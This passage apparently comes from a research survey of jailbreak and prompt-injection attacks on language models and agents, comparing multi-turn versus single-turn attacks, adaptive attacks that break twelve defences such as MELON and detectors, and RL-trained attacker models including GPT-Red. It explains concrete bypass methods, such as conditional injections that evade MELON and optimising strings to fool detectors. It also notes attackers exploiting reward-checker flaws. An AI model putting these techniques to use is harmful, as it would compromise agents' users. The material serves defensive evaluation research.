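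They also measured how much an attacker gains by adapting to the target's replies. They compared a fixed plan with one that language-model agents revised as they went, keeping the underlying attack, turn budget and number of retries the same. The agents' success rate was 20 to 28 percentage points higher on all four targets. On Gemini 3.1 Flash, the newest of the four, it rose from 27% to 47%. The agents also had more planning resources, so adapting to the replies may account for only part of the gain.

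### Budgets and judges

Published multi-turn attacks use their own budgets and judges, so their success rates are hard to compare. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five of these attacks from interchangeable parts: the judge, the overall strategy, the writing of each prompt, the repair of failed prompts, and the rules for when to continue, retry or restart. They ran all five on 159 HarmBench requests.

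The first change cut the attack budget from up to 50 messages with the target to ten, with no more than three retries per turn and no restarts. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 88% to 72% on GPT-4o and from 57% to 32% on GPT-5. ActorBreaker, which can switch to a different line of questioning when one fails, lost more than half its success rate on all four targets. Crescendo's success rate hardly changed. A good part of some attacks' reported strength therefore comes from the number of tries, while Crescendo seems to need few.

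The judge mattered even more for some methods. Zhang and colleagues rescored the results under the original budgets, requiring three judges to agree that an attack had succeeded. On GPT-4o, the success rate of an attack called Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) fell from 87% to 18%, while Crescendo's fell only from 74% to 65%.

That drop also affects how to read the table above, because its escalating attacker follows the FITD method. A lenient judge is more likely to find a success in a long, cooperative conversation than in a string of refusals, so leniency could exaggerate the difference between escalating and nagging, though it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

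With the small budget and the strict count, Crescendo was the best attack on three of the four targets, at 67% on GPT-4o, 64% on Llama-3-70B and 46% on Llama-3-8B. Attacks succeeded less often on GPT-5, where X-Teaming did best at 25% and Crescendo reached 18%.

Zhang and colleagues swapped parts between attacks and found that the part that writes the prompts made the largest difference. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after reading the last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Combining Crescendo's writing with X-Teaming's rules for repair and retrying outperformed both original attacks on 19 of 21 models.

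Repeating the whole attack a few times also raised Crescendo's success rate considerably. Crescendo follows the same strategy each time, but the attacker model's wording varies at random. X-Teaming prepared a different strategy for each run, but it improved more slowly and reached about the same success rate. Several attempts with one good strategy therefore seem to matter more than having many strategies.

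All five attacks in MT-JailBench are multi-turn. Its experiments show why some conversations work better than others, but don't compare them with a single-message attack given the same budget.

### Fifteen rounds with no memory

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), presented at ICML 2026, introduces a benchmark that isolates what an attacker gains by learning from the defender's responses. Language models attack agents in 21 scenarios, reading the defender's earlier responses and changing their approach from round to round. The paper calls these attacks "multi-turn", but the defender keeps no memory and treats every message as the start of a new interaction.

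The attacker's success rate is 0 to 1% if only the first message counts, and rises to between 8.3 and 19.0% over 15 rounds. The increase has to come from the additional tries and what the attacker learns between them, because the defender never sees the earlier messages and so can't be influenced by them.

Those two are difficult to separate. Fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, so at the upper end of the first-round range, repetition alone could produce much of the increase. The first message may also be a poor measure of what one message can do, because an attacker that expects fifteen rounds has good reason to use the first one to explore.

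Attack success rates varied widely between scenarios. The average rates were about the same for Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. Attacker models also found different attacks, so three together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

### Cisco's test of closed models

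The broadest recent comparison of the two kinds of attack comes from Cisco, which sells security products for AI. In May 2026, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, published results for 15 closed models. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn part consists of 6,986 attacks across all the models, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies by taking on a persona, say, or by reframing a refused request. A selection of the results:

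| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn results don't predict how a model will do in a conversation, and the table supports this. Nova 2 Lite does far worse than GPT-5.4 in the first column but better in the second.

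The difference between the columns doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone. Cisco's team assembled the prompts partly for their high success rates, and Conley and Chang don't describe matching the two parts by goal or number of tries. The multi-turn rate is also the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations, and each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average. The three Nova models did much better in the multi-turn test, which is hard to explain if the only difference was that the attacker could keep talking. More likely, the two parts asked for different things in different ways.

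Crescendo was the strongest method in most of MT-JailBench's comparisons, but it had the lowest average success rate of the five strategies that Conley and Chang analyse, at 20%. Role play had the highest, at 30%. Crescendo's gradual escalation may have become less effective on newer models, or Cisco may have carried it out less skilfully. Cisco tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would add.

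### Conversation or retries?

The sceptical view is that multi-turn attacks succeed mainly because the attacker gets to try again. A 2025 paper, "Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem", compares them with resampling single prompts and, judging by its title, leans towards this view.

A fair test would give multi-turn and single-turn attacks the same attacker, goals, targets and judge, and count every reply from the target, including the ones that backtracking erases. With a budget of thirty replies, for example, the multi-turn attacker could hold three conversations of ten turns, and the single-turn attacker could send thirty separate messages. The single-turn attacker would also need to see all the earlier replies. Otherwise the test couldn't separate the effect of the target's memory from the effect of the attacker's. Comparing these results with those of an attacker who sends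 thirty prompts without reading any replies would show how much the feedback helps. The single messages should also come from a good single-turn method such as TAP, since slight rewordings of a refused request are easy to beat.

None of the experiments above meets all these conditions. Jain and colleagues come close, and rerunning their benchmark with defenders that remember the conversation would meet the remaining conditions. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues could do much the same by letting their persistent attacker start over after each refusal.

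The evidence so far supports the narrower conclusion that careful escalation works much better than repeatedly pressing a model in one conversation, even if lenient judging inflates the difference. Jain and colleagues found that retries also work on models from 2026 without any shared conversation. Conversation probably has some separate effect, especially against defences that look at one message at a time. Nobody has measured that effect cleanly, and the reported gaps between single-turn and multi-turn success rates almost certainly overstate it.

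## What does it mean for an attack to adapt to the defence?

An attacker can learn from the target's replies during a conversation or a series of retries, and also from what the defence's builders disclose. Researchers usually publish a paper and often the code, and companies describe their safeguards to customers. The defence is finished by then, but the attacker can still read about it, experiment and design an attack against it. Nasr and colleagues named their paper "The Attacker Moves Second" after this order of events.

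A static attack predates the test, and often the defence itself, so it shows only how the defence copes with an attacker who doesn't know about it. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model, distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A defence-unaware attacker prepares jailbreaks for the undefended model. A defence-aware attacker knows that something rewrites the prompts, but not which rule it follows. A rule-aware attacker knows the rule and can optimise against the whole system. The experiments in *AlcaTRAz* use fixed attacks, so they test the defence only against a defence-unaware attacker, and the paper does not claim that the defence would withstand a rule-aware one.

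### From ciphers to image classifiers

Defenders were warned about this in 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in an article on military cryptography that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key must be secret, and an army can change a key much faster than it can replace a cipher.

Researchers who defended image classifiers took some years to apply the same standard. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist an attacker who had the model's weights. Such an attacker normally uses the gradient to decide how to change the pixels. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding a processing step with sudden jumps or by altering each image at random. Images that fooled the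 classifier still existed, but standard attacks failed to find them, so the defences looked strong.

One of the adaptive attacks is simple enough to write down. Suppose the defence cleans up an image x with a function g and passes the result to the classifier f. The function g has no usable gradient, but a cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can therefore treat the derivative of g as 1:

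gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x)

The attacker runs the image through the real defence, but ignores the cleaning step when working out which way to change the pixels. With this trick and two related ones, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the defences.

In adversarial training, developers compute fresh attacks during training and teach the classifier to resist them. This defence did not depend on hiding the gradient, and it kept 47% accuracy under attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but the method scales poorly to large models and protects only against the kind of attack used in training.

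Athalye and colleagues also pointed out that testing a defence is hard because an attacker has to find only one way past it, while the defender has to show that no attack works.

By 2020, nearly all new papers on image defences included an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke thirteen of these defences. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse, unchanged, an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks were consistently simpler than the originals and used well-known tools. But no single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

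### Eight defences for agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to prompt injection in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They took 100 cases from InjecAgent, the benchmark that gives an agent a poisoned tool result, and attacked agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each attack added an optimised string to the planted instruction. Most of the strings came from GCG, the gradient search that finds suffixes for jailbreaks, which here looked for a string that would make the agent begin a call to the attacker's tool.

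They adapted the search to each of eight defences:

| Defence | What it does | How the attack adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector, language-model detector | Flags tool results that look like injections | Optimises one string to steer the agent and fool the detector |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks improbable text | Builds the string from left to right out of plausible tokens |
| Warning, delimiters, sandwiching | Changes the prompt around the tool result | Optimises the string with the changed prompt in place |
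| Paraphrasing | Rewrites outside text to break up optimised strings | Adds a second string that gets the paraphraser to reproduce the first |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains the agent on attacks it resisted | Optimises the string on the retrained agent |

For the detectors, the search minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect

L_attack falls as the agent becomes more likely to call the attacker's tool, L_detect falls as the detector becomes more likely to let the text through, and α sets the balance between the two losses. The fine-tuned detector caught 61% of the original injections, but after the joint search it caught 1% on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

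Without any defence, the plain instructions succeeded in 56% of cases on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. Adversarial fine-tuning cut the Vicuna figure to 12%. The adapted attacks succeeded in more than 50% of cases against every defence tested on each agent, though the Llama agent's fixed format ruled out testing delimiters and sandwiching. These rates are higher than the undefended ones because the plain instructions had no optimised strings, not because the defences made the agents more vulnerable.

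To check whether any optimised string would have beaten these defences, Zhan and colleagues also tried strings that GCG had optimised against the undefended agents. With the perplexity filter in place, these succeeded in 24% of cases on Vicuna and 22% on Llama, compared with 76% and 61% for the adapted strings. Against paraphrasing, adapting raised the success rate from 53% to 79% on Vicuna and from 8% to 54% on Llama. This is good evidence that adapting itself matters, at least for the two defences that target optimised strings.

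The attacker in these tests has the weights of the agent and the detector, knows the wording of every prompt, and optimises a new string for each case with the user's request already in view. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant would not have all of this access. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone, and they acknowledge that a combination might resist attacks better. Their strings controlled only the agent's first action, which made data theft harder because it requires two actions. On average, the adapted attacks succeeded in 68% of theft cases on Vicuna and 57% on Llama, compared with 90% and 87% for attacks that needed a single harmful action.

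### One loop, run in four ways

Nasr and colleagues, a team with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released the broadest test of this kind in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They argued that researchers were testing language-model defences less rigorously than others had tested image defences a decade earlier. Many papers reused a fixed set of old prompts, while others ran a generic attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence.

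Their own attacks all follow a loop with four steps:

1. Propose: generate candidate texts.
2. Score: send them to the defended system and measure how close each one comes to the goal.
3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
4. Update: use the results to change how the next candidates are generated, and return to step 1.

GCG and PAIR already fit this description, so the loop alone makes an attack iterative but not adaptive. An attack is adaptive when the system that produces the scores includes the defence, or when the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to write the candidates.

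Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways. The gradient version was ordinary GCG, which they used on only one defence.

In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacker model proposes a text, receives the target's output and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It runs 32 of these sessions for each case, and training then adjusts its weights to favour the texts that scored well. The attacker model was also given the methodology section of the paper that introduced the defence, so it had a description of the defence before it attacked. This kind of attacker can earn high scores in ways that reveal nothing about the defence. In one test, it learned to repeat a target phrase over and over, which scored well because models tend to echo repeated text.

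The search version keeps the attacker model's weights fixed and stores past attempts in a database. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a sample of these attempts with their results and writes new variations. A second model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no score would not distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario.

The fourth version used people, in a public contest.

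### Twelve defences in four families

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defences and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to succeed. The table shows the result of the best automated attack. For the prompt-injection defences tested on AgentDojo, an agent benchmark with working email, Slack and travel tools, a scenario counts as broken if any query succeeds.

| Family | Defence | How it works | Attack success |
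|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a protective prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt its own harmful output | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
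| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains a model to resist injections, including in agents | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Small trained detector | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Small trained detector | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Small trained detector | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Google's commercial detector | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
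| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The figures for Spotlighting, sandwiching and the detectors come from agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the figure for MELON comes from one built on Llama-3.3-70B. The benchmarks also differ, so the table is not a ranking of the defences.

Models with prompting defences failed in much the same way as a model with no defence. Most of the texts that succeeded against StruQ and similar training were written to look like a system prompt, a kind of attack the training evidently hadn't covered well enough.

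The detectors faced a harder problem, because many successful injections didn't look like attacks. One presented deleting a file as a routine step in a company's procedure for rescheduling meetings. A detector that blocks such text will also block real office instructions. Protect AI and PIGuard already blocked so much legitimate text that the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed fell from 74% to 39%.

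The attack on Data Sentinel redefined the user's task, so that a model supposed to judge a text's sentiment classified the text as spam or normal instead. The model still repeated the key, and it did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

Nasr and colleagues did not test defences in which the agent settles on its plan before it reads any outside text, because the attacks would necessarily fail in most of the scenarios they chose.

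### What the static test missed

The gap between static and adaptive results is largest for Spotlighting and sandwiching. AgentDojo's standard template, a single handwritten text, succeeded in as few as 1% of scenarios, while the search reached 95% or more on three of the four models tested. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. The next table compares two ordinary models.

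| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

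The static test is useless for judging a defence on GPT-5 Mini, because the template never works on that model even with no defence. Any defence would get a perfect score. The search shows that the undefended model is vulnerable in three-quarters of the scenarios.

The top row also shows that much of the gap appears even without a defence, so that part can't come from adapting to one. The static test gives the attacker one text, while the search lets the attacker send 800 queries and learn from each. The difference between the columns therefore combines the effect of retries with the effect of adapting to the defence.

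GPT-5 Mini is a partial exception to the paper's claim that prompting defences add no robustness, because Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on it from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget, such as several searches in parallel, would raise the rate. That seems likely given how much individual runs vary, but they didn't test it.

MELON shows why an old attack can miss a weakness that a new one finds. The defence first runs the agent normally and records its tool calls. It then runs the agent again with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes one of the same calls in the second run, the instruction to make it must have come from the tool results, so MELON raises an alarm.

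The instruction in AgentDojo's template does not depend on the user's request, so an agent that obeys it will tend to make the same tool call in both runs, which is what MELON checks for. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template never succeeded.

An attacker who has read about MELON can plant text that tells the agent to carry out the harmful action during the user's real task, but to do something harmless if it is only summarising. The two runs then differ, so MELON does not detect the attack. Such a condition would have served no purpose before MELON existed, so older test sets are unlikely to contain it.

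MELON also shows more clearly how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search broke 76% of scenarios without being told about MELON, by finding, by chance, texts that worked only in the first run. With a full description of the defence, it broke 95%. Most of the success therefore came from persistent searching, and knowledge of the defence closed most of the remaining gap to 100%. MELON also relied on keeping its summarising prompt secret, but this protected it less well than the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle would, because the attacker only had to know roughly what instructions the prompt contained.

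### The contest

More than 500 people took part in the human version, which offered 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed text into a web page, which inserted it into an AgentDojo tool result. They then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so people had a reason to shorten attacks that already worked. They could see the user's task and the attacker's goal, but not the model's real name, and nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

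Participants beat every challenge. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Since they didn't know about the defences, they could adapt their attacks only by trial and error.

Individually, people did less well than their collective result suggests. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios on which the search was also run. The best of them broke 75% of the scenarios, compared with 69% for the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

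Success rates per submission were much lower than the rates per scenario. In MELON's one scenario, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on succeeded without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. MELON made little difference on GPT-5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). These rates include submissions from beginners and experts, as well as repeats of the same text, so small differences mean little. But MELON's results on Gemini show that a defence can stop nearly all individual attempts and still fail when many people attack it.

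### The case against fixed test sets

Nasr and colleagues' argument against static tests is partly statistical. A developer who trains a defence on known attacks and tests it on similar ones can't tell whether it has learned to recognise attacks in general or just those attacks. In most uses of machine learning, an overfitted model is still helpful when familiar cases come up, but an attacker will look for unfamiliar ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

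Later work also finds a gap between static and adaptive attacks, though not always such a large one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive attack. The average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on a small Qwen model, and by 11.5 percentage points on a small Llama model. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the best defences in the static test, but adaptive attacks on defences in this group succeeded up to 50% of the time. The adaptive attacker saw the result of each try and revised the injection, so these figures also include the benefit of retries.

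*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most red-team evaluations of defences still use static sets of attacks, and Jain and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks for agents do the same. Static sets take little effort to run and make papers easy to compare. An adaptive test takes skill and effort, and the defence's inventors, who are in the best position to run one, have little incentive to break their own defence.

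A static test is still informative when a defence fails it, because one working attack is enough to show a weakness. Passing it is much less informative. An adaptive test gives stronger evidence when a defence passes, but the next attacker may still be better. Nasr and colleagues think researchers who propose a defence should try as hard as they can to break it, and that the most they can then report is that they failed to do so.

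### Is such an attacker realistic?

Nasr and colleagues give their attacker ample computing power because they are testing whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. If an attack fails only because the tester ran out of money, the result doesn't show that the defence is strong. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but breaking encryption would take more computation than any existing technology can provide. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not provide that level of protection.

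A company that runs an email assistant might reasonably object to testing defences against an attacker with nearly unlimited resources. Few criminals will rent a cluster to read one person's email, and those who try may run out of attempts before they succeed. The attacker in these experiments also gets information that a real one might lack, such as a detector's confidence score after every query. On this view, a defence that makes attacks slower, more expensive or easier to spot is useful, just as a bicycle lock that takes ten minutes to cut still prevents many thefts. These tests don't measure that benefit.

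Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, described a more restricted attacker a year before Nasr's paper. The attacker sends a single message, can't change the system prompt or write the start of the reply, and has to use text that looks reasonably natural. Boreiko and colleagues also count the basic arithmetic operations needed to produce each jailbreak, so a reader can see how much computation a given success rate requires.

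Their test for natural text uses a table of how often each token follows another in a trillion tokens of ordinary writing and code. For a window of eight tokens, w₁ to w₈, which contains seven neighbouring pairs, the perplexity is

PPL = [ 1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇) ]^(1/7)

Rare pairs raise the score. The filter blocks a message if any window's score reaches 38,276, a threshold chosen to let 99.9% of ordinary text through.

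Unadapted suffixes from GCG and from random search, the method Andriushchenko and colleagues used with a handwritten template, almost never got through the filter, which requires natural-looking text. A static test would therefore have made the filter look like excellent protection against them. Boreiko and colleagues then changed both searches to consider only tokens that pass the filter. Averaged over ten open models, the filter lowered the success rate of random search, the strongest attack, only from 89% to 82% of requests, and that of GCG from 28% to 24%. PAIR, whose prompts already read like ordinary English, stayed at 13%.

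A stricter threshold helps more but may block more normal inputs. When the filter passes only 95% of ordinary text, random search has difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. Even the lenient threshold rejected 29% of the test requests when they were translated into German and 69% when they were translated into Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English.

On Llama-2-7B, adapting to the filter raised the median computation for an attack by about half. Adapting to another common filter, which uses the language model's own perplexity scores, took nearly seven times as much computation as attacking with no filter. The attacks succeeded 62% of the time against both filters. Someone with little computation available would have found the second filter much harder to beat and might have called it more robust. Boreiko and colleagues reject that conclusion. They say the second filter creates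 a false sense of security, and they prefer the first partly because researchers have enough computation to attack it properly.

So the two sides are closer than the objection suggests. Boreiko's attackers know the filter and optimise against it, as do Nasr's, and neither group accepts that a defence is robust just because attacking it takes a lot of resources. Nasr and colleagues also grant that detectors are useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers. A restricted threat model can justify limits on the attacker's inputs and resources, but not testing with attacks that ignore the defence.

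The assumption of ample computing power also mattered less in practice than it sounds. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting or sandwiching, it typically needed only 14 queries. Anyone can download three of the four detectors, so an attacker can run them and get their confidence scores. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) goes further and calls an attacker trained directly on the defended model "a more realistic deployment threat model" than a static benchmark. That is fair for a public product that attackers can practise on, but less so for a private system they can't reach.

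The number of queries an attacker can make matters more when the target is hard to break. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full query budget. Limiting an attacker to 150 queries would therefore prevent more than half of the attacks that succeed at the full budget, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who first practises somewhere the limit doesn't apply.

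## What happens when the attacker is a trained model?

Unlike PAIR and TAP, reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker model's weights after each batch of attempts, which makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that worked. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues trained attackers this way against particular defences. By 2026, trained attackers could also break models they had not been trained against.

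### How success changes the attacker

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramer, 2026) treats writing an attack as a series of decisions. The attacker model chooses each token based on the user's task, the attacker's goal and the tokens it has written so far. A program then tests the finished text on an agent in AgentDojo. The model receives a reward only at the end, and the reward doesn't show which tokens helped.

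RL-Hammer, which Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, learns from these rewards with a standard algorithm called GRPO, according to *PISmith* (2026). GRPO compares several attacks on the same scenario:

1. The attacker model writes K different injections.
2. The target reads each one in a separate run.
3. A checker gives each injection a reward r, which is 1 if the target carried out the attacker's goal and 0 if it didn't.
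4. The algorithm calculates how far each reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations: A = (r − average) / standard deviation.
5. Training makes the attacker model more likely to write the injections with a positive A and less likely to write the others.

Suppose one injection out of ten succeeds. The average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the successful injection gets an advantage (A) of 3 and each failure gets about −0.33. Training then makes the attacker model much more likely to produce the text that worked and slightly less likely to produce the rest.

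If all ten fail, every A is zero and the attacker model has no success to learn from. The same happens if all ten succeed. If each injection succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

The chance that a group of ten injections includes at least one success is about 65% when one injection in ten succeeds, but only 1% when one in a thousand does. Against a strong target, the attacker can therefore learn nothing from nearly all of its queries. Chen and colleagues point out that successes are especially rare for injections because the agent has to call a specific tool with the correct parameters. For a jailbreak, general compliance may be enough.

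RL-Hammer's solution is to train at the same time against a second model that is easier to fool. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses RL-Hammer to test a defence, weights the reward from the real target three times as heavily as the reward from the easier model, so an injection that fools only the easier model still earns some reward. PISmith rewards the attacker model for varying its text when successes are rare, and gives extra weight to the few successes it finds. In PISmith's own tests on InjecAgent with GPT-5-nano as the target, plain GRPO succeeded in 11% of attempts, RL-Hammer in 86% and PISmith in 95%.

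Training can also fit an attack to a particular defence. *Heads of Security* (2026) gives examples from two RL-Hammer attackers, each trained against a different defence. One wrote long texts that kept repeating the requested action, while the other wrote shorter texts claiming that the agent already had the necessary permissions. The printed examples from the first attacker succeeded and those from the second failed, but the examples cover only two goals, so they show little beyond the difference in style.

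### A curriculum of harder targets

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, found that two methods for training attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, failed completely against two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6 Terra. The attacker, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, never succeeded at the start of training, so it had nothing to learn from. They solved this by training it against a sequence of increasingly robust targets, keeping the attack tasks and the learning algorithm (PISmith) the same.

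The table shows ASR@10 on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection cases involving shopping, GitHub and daily life.

| Training targets | Tested on Luna | Tested on Terra |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model only (PISmith) | 0% | 0% |
| The tested model and a weak model together (RL-Hammer) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | – | 1.6% |
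| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

After training on an easy target, the attacker must succeed occasionally against the next one to keep learning. Yin and colleagues check this before each stage by freezing the attacker and testing it on the next target. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After further training on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, a low rate for an attack but enough for training to continue.

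GPT-4o-mini was a bad first target, perhaps because the attacker trained on it wrote the kind of text that robust models have learned to reject. In a case that Yin and colleagues print, this attacker wrote in capital letters and ordered the agent to abandon the user's task. The attackers trained on the other models kept the user's task and presented the malicious action as a step that had to come first. The attacker trained on all three models wrote the shortest text and used little pressure, listing the malicious action as the first part of the user's own request.

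The 45% for Terra somewhat overstates the attacker's success on new cases, since it includes the GitHub cases used for training. The attacker broke 58.3% of the GitHub cases, 45.0% of the daily-life cases and 31.7% of the shopping cases. Its success on the daily-life and shopping cases, which were not used for training, shows that it had learned more than the answers to its training cases.

The Terra attacker also worked on six models from other companies that it had not been trained against. Within ten attempts, its success rate ranged from 21.8% of cases on Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The same small model without any attack training broke no cases on five of the six models and 0.2% on the sixth, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Further training against Muse Spark 1.2 raised the attacker's success rate on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. Without retraining, the same attacker broke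 73.9% of cases on the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta reported was better at resisting injections.

These results matter for the stranger who can send only one email, because the stranger can practise on models anyone can rent and doesn't need a copy of the victim's product. However, Yin and colleagues give their attacker the user's exact request and tell it where the injected text will appear, and a stranger would have to guess both.

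### GPT-Red

Yin's attacker practises on models that don't change during training. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play, in which the defenders learn at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives the main results. In the accompanying paper, also called *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe one round of training:

1. A program picks a task, a defender model and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to a web address. It also picks the place where the attacker may write.
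2. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text in that place. It drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, reads the results and revises.
3. GPT-Red submits one final attack. Automatic checks give it no reward if the attack breaks the rules of the scenario.
4. The program inserts the attack and the defender continues its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well by simply stopping work.
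6. Training updates both models.

Each scenario's threat model specifies what GPT-Red controls and what counts as success. For indirect injections, GPT-Red can change one tool result or a small set of files, but never privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. As feedback, it sometimes sees everything the defender did after reading the attack, and often it also gets token probabilities.

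OpenAI trained GPT-Red on an unusually large scale, starting from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 product. Using several defenders was also important, because in early experiments with just one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed models, attacks that broke one model often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

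One attack the trained model found was text that imitates the target's own reasoning, which Ye and colleagues also found independently. OpenAI reports that these attacks reach success rates of 95% or more on GPT-5.1, but stay below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the GPT-5.6 family.

Trained attackers also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one example, the system prompt forbids symbols and pictograms, and the attack asks for a reply in Chinese. The automatic checker counts Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so the attacker gets its reward even though the model has arguably done nothing wrong. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities.

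### People, practice and a vending machine

OpenAI's main comparison uses scenarios from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human red teamers in 13%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

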